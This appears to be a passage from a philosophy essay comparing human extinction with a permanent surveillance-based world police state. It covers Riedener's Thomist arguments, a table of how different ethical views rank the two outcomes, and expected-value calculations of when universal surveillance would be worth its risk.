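Riedener's first objection comes from natural law. Aquinas thought that God's plan for us shows in our natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, and extinction would be a complete and irreversible failure to fulfil it. The second objection is that we would be guilty of pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. We would have overestimated our mastery of our inventions and made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. The third is that humans are the only bodily creatures made in God's image, so the universe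 without them would be poorer in kind and not just in degree.

Riedener thinks Christians who reject Aquinas's stricter teachings, such as those on sex, can accept these arguments, and that people without religious beliefs can accept versions of them. He also answers believers who trust God to prevent extinction, saying that trusting in providence doesn't excuse drivers from checking their brakes and that the Bible contains more visions of the end of the world than promises that we will be spared.

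The resulting duty is to take due care, and giving more to the poor doesn't make up for breaking it. Aquinas also held that some acts are evil whatever their result, which limits what we may do to prevent extinction. Riedener expects this limit to matter little in practice, because research and diplomacy don't involve such acts. But it would matter a great deal if the police proposed to imprison a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter.

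Riedener considers only extinction risks, so he gives no verdict on the police state. His arguments from natural law and from the value of humanity seem to apply to it only weakly, since people under such a regime would still have children and still be made in God's image. The charge of pride fits rulers who claim power over everyone's life and death. Aquinas called tyranny unjust because it serves the ruler rather than the common good, and he allowed people to resist a tyrant unless the upheaval would do more harm than the tyrant's rule. A Thomist would probably call a permanent police state a terrible injustice but consider extinction worse. A regime that permanently stamped out religion would be a harder case, because Aquinas thought that humans exist in order to know God.

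### Whether the police state depends less on values

| View | Is extinction a catastrophe? | Is a permanent world police state a catastrophe? | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes, an enormous one | Yes, if it greatly lowers total welfare | Extinction, unless life under the regime is not worth living |
| Person-affecting | Yes, for the people it kills | Yes, for those alive at the takeover; for later generations, only if their lives are miserable | Violent extinction, unless later lives are miserable |
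| Strictly suffering-focused | No, if it is painless | Yes, if it adds to suffering | The police state |
| Liberal or republican | Yes, because it ends free lives | Yes, even if its subjects are content | The police state, if freedom has absolute priority; otherwise usually extinction |
| Thomist | Yes, if humans cause it | Probably; Riedener does not say | Probably extinction |

The table supports Greaves's remark that people who deny that extinction is enormously bad may still count a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. The only plain "no" is the strict suffering-focused view's entry for extinction. This might suggest that the badness of a police state depends less on one's values than the badness of extinction does.

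Some of this difference comes from how we describe the two events. Greaves has in mind a takeover that leaves most future people in "very low-welfare conditions", so the description already includes much of what makes it bad, while the word "extinction" does not. If we describe the regime just as neutrally, as a permanent world government with constant surveillance, secret police and arbitrary punishment, the minister who prefers order to freedom will deny that it is a catastrophe, and a utilitarian who thinks its well-fed subjects have good lives may agree with him. If we instead describe extinction as eight billion people dying in terror, nearly everyone will call it a catastrophe.

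A police state still differs from extinction in that its victims exist. On the total view, extinction is bad mostly because future lives never begin, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is a loss to anyone. One can condemn the police state without taking a side in that dispute, but one has to decide what makes a life go well, whether contentment counts when the state has produced it, and how much freedom matters. The verdicts on extinction and the police state depend on different values, and it isn't clear that either depends on fewer.

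The disagreement is also a problem for the expected-value definition of existential catastrophe, which measures an event's damage against the damage that extinction would do. Suppose a negative utilitarian values the free future at −10 and extinction at 0. Extinction then "destroys" −10 units, so if the threshold is half of what extinction destroys (α = 0.5), any event that destroys more than −5 counts as an existential catastrophe. An event that *improved* the future from −10 to −7 would destroy −3 and so qualify. Greaves accepts that people who don't think extinction is very bad will need a different benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

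### When surveillance is worth the risk

Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct without universal surveillance and a 2% chance with it. Both figures are best treated as invented, though the first is close to the 19% that risk experts gave for this century in an informal 2008 poll, according to Riedener. Let *q* be the chance that the surveillance system becomes a permanent police state if humanity survives. As in the earlier examples, a free future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a permanent police state 2.

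Without surveillance, the expected value is 0.8 × 100, or 80. With it, the expected value is

0.98 × [100(1 − *q*) + 2*q*] = 98 − 96.04*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 18/96.04, so surveillance has the higher expected value only if the chance of permanence is below about 19%. If life under the police state is so bad that we value it at −100, the expected value with surveillance becomes 98 − 196*q*, and the break-even chance falls to about 9%. The table adds some of the other values considered so far.

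| Whose values | Free future | Extinction | Police state | Surveillance pays if *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who thinks a well-run regime is fairly good | 100 | 0 | 60 | Below about 46% |
| The original example | 100 | 0 | 2 | Below about 19% |
| Someone who thinks the regime is as bad as freedom is good | 100 | 0 | −100 | Below about 9% |
| The minister who prefers order | 40 | 0 | 100 | Anything |
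| A negative utilitarian | −10 | 0 | −100 | Nothing: it never pays |

The minister would welcome permanence, so a higher *q* makes the system more attractive to him. The negative utilitarian would reject the surveillance even if it could never become permanent, because the system would keep humanity alive.

Nobody knows what *q* would be. Caplan puts the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 5%, but he does not assume that anyone first fits the whole population with cameras. If someone did, the chance would presumably be higher.

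### What the numbers leave out

The calculation compares universal surveillance with doing nothing. Suppose licensing laboratories and stockpiling vaccines would cut the extinction risk from 20% to 8%, with only a 1% chance of leading to a permanent police state. If the police state is valued at 2, these measures have an expected value of about 91, and universal surveillance has a higher expected value only if *q* is below about 7%.

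The estimate also needs correcting in the other direction, because a world without surveillance may end in tyranny too, perhaps after an attack leads terrified people to demand it. A 5% chance of this would raise the original break-even point from about 19% to about 23%. Anyone who thinks, as Aquinas did, that some acts are wrong whatever their result will want to know, before considering any numbers, what the officers would do to people.

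The largest omission is the harm to people who live under surveillance that works as intended and eventually ends. If it lasts a hundred years and halves the value of each year, a human future of ten thousand years loses 0.5% of its value, and the break-even point falls only from 18.7% to 18.3%. But a woman of thirty-five with fifty years to live would lose half the value of her remaining life.

It is hard to say how much worse a year under surveillance would be. Bostrom thinks that surveillance might increase trust, since people would have less to fear from criminals. The Stasi's informers seem to have had the opposite effect, but they were people's friends and colleagues, and being recorded by a camera around the neck would not be quite the same betrayal. There is some evidence that surveillance changes behaviour even in a democracy. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that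 visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the American government was monitoring.

The woman can work out whether surveillance is worth it for her own life. She has an 80% chance of fifty free years without it and a 98% chance of fifty watched years with it. If extinction would come at once, surveillance is worth it to her only if a watched year is at least 82% as good as a free one. If extinction would come halfway through the fifty years, she would lose less by it, and a watched year would have to be about 91% as good. A neighbour whose habits nobody minds might value a watched year at 99% of a free one. If the woman belongs to a religion that most people around her despise, she might value it at 50%, and as far as her own life is concerned she would do better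 to risk extinction without surveillance.
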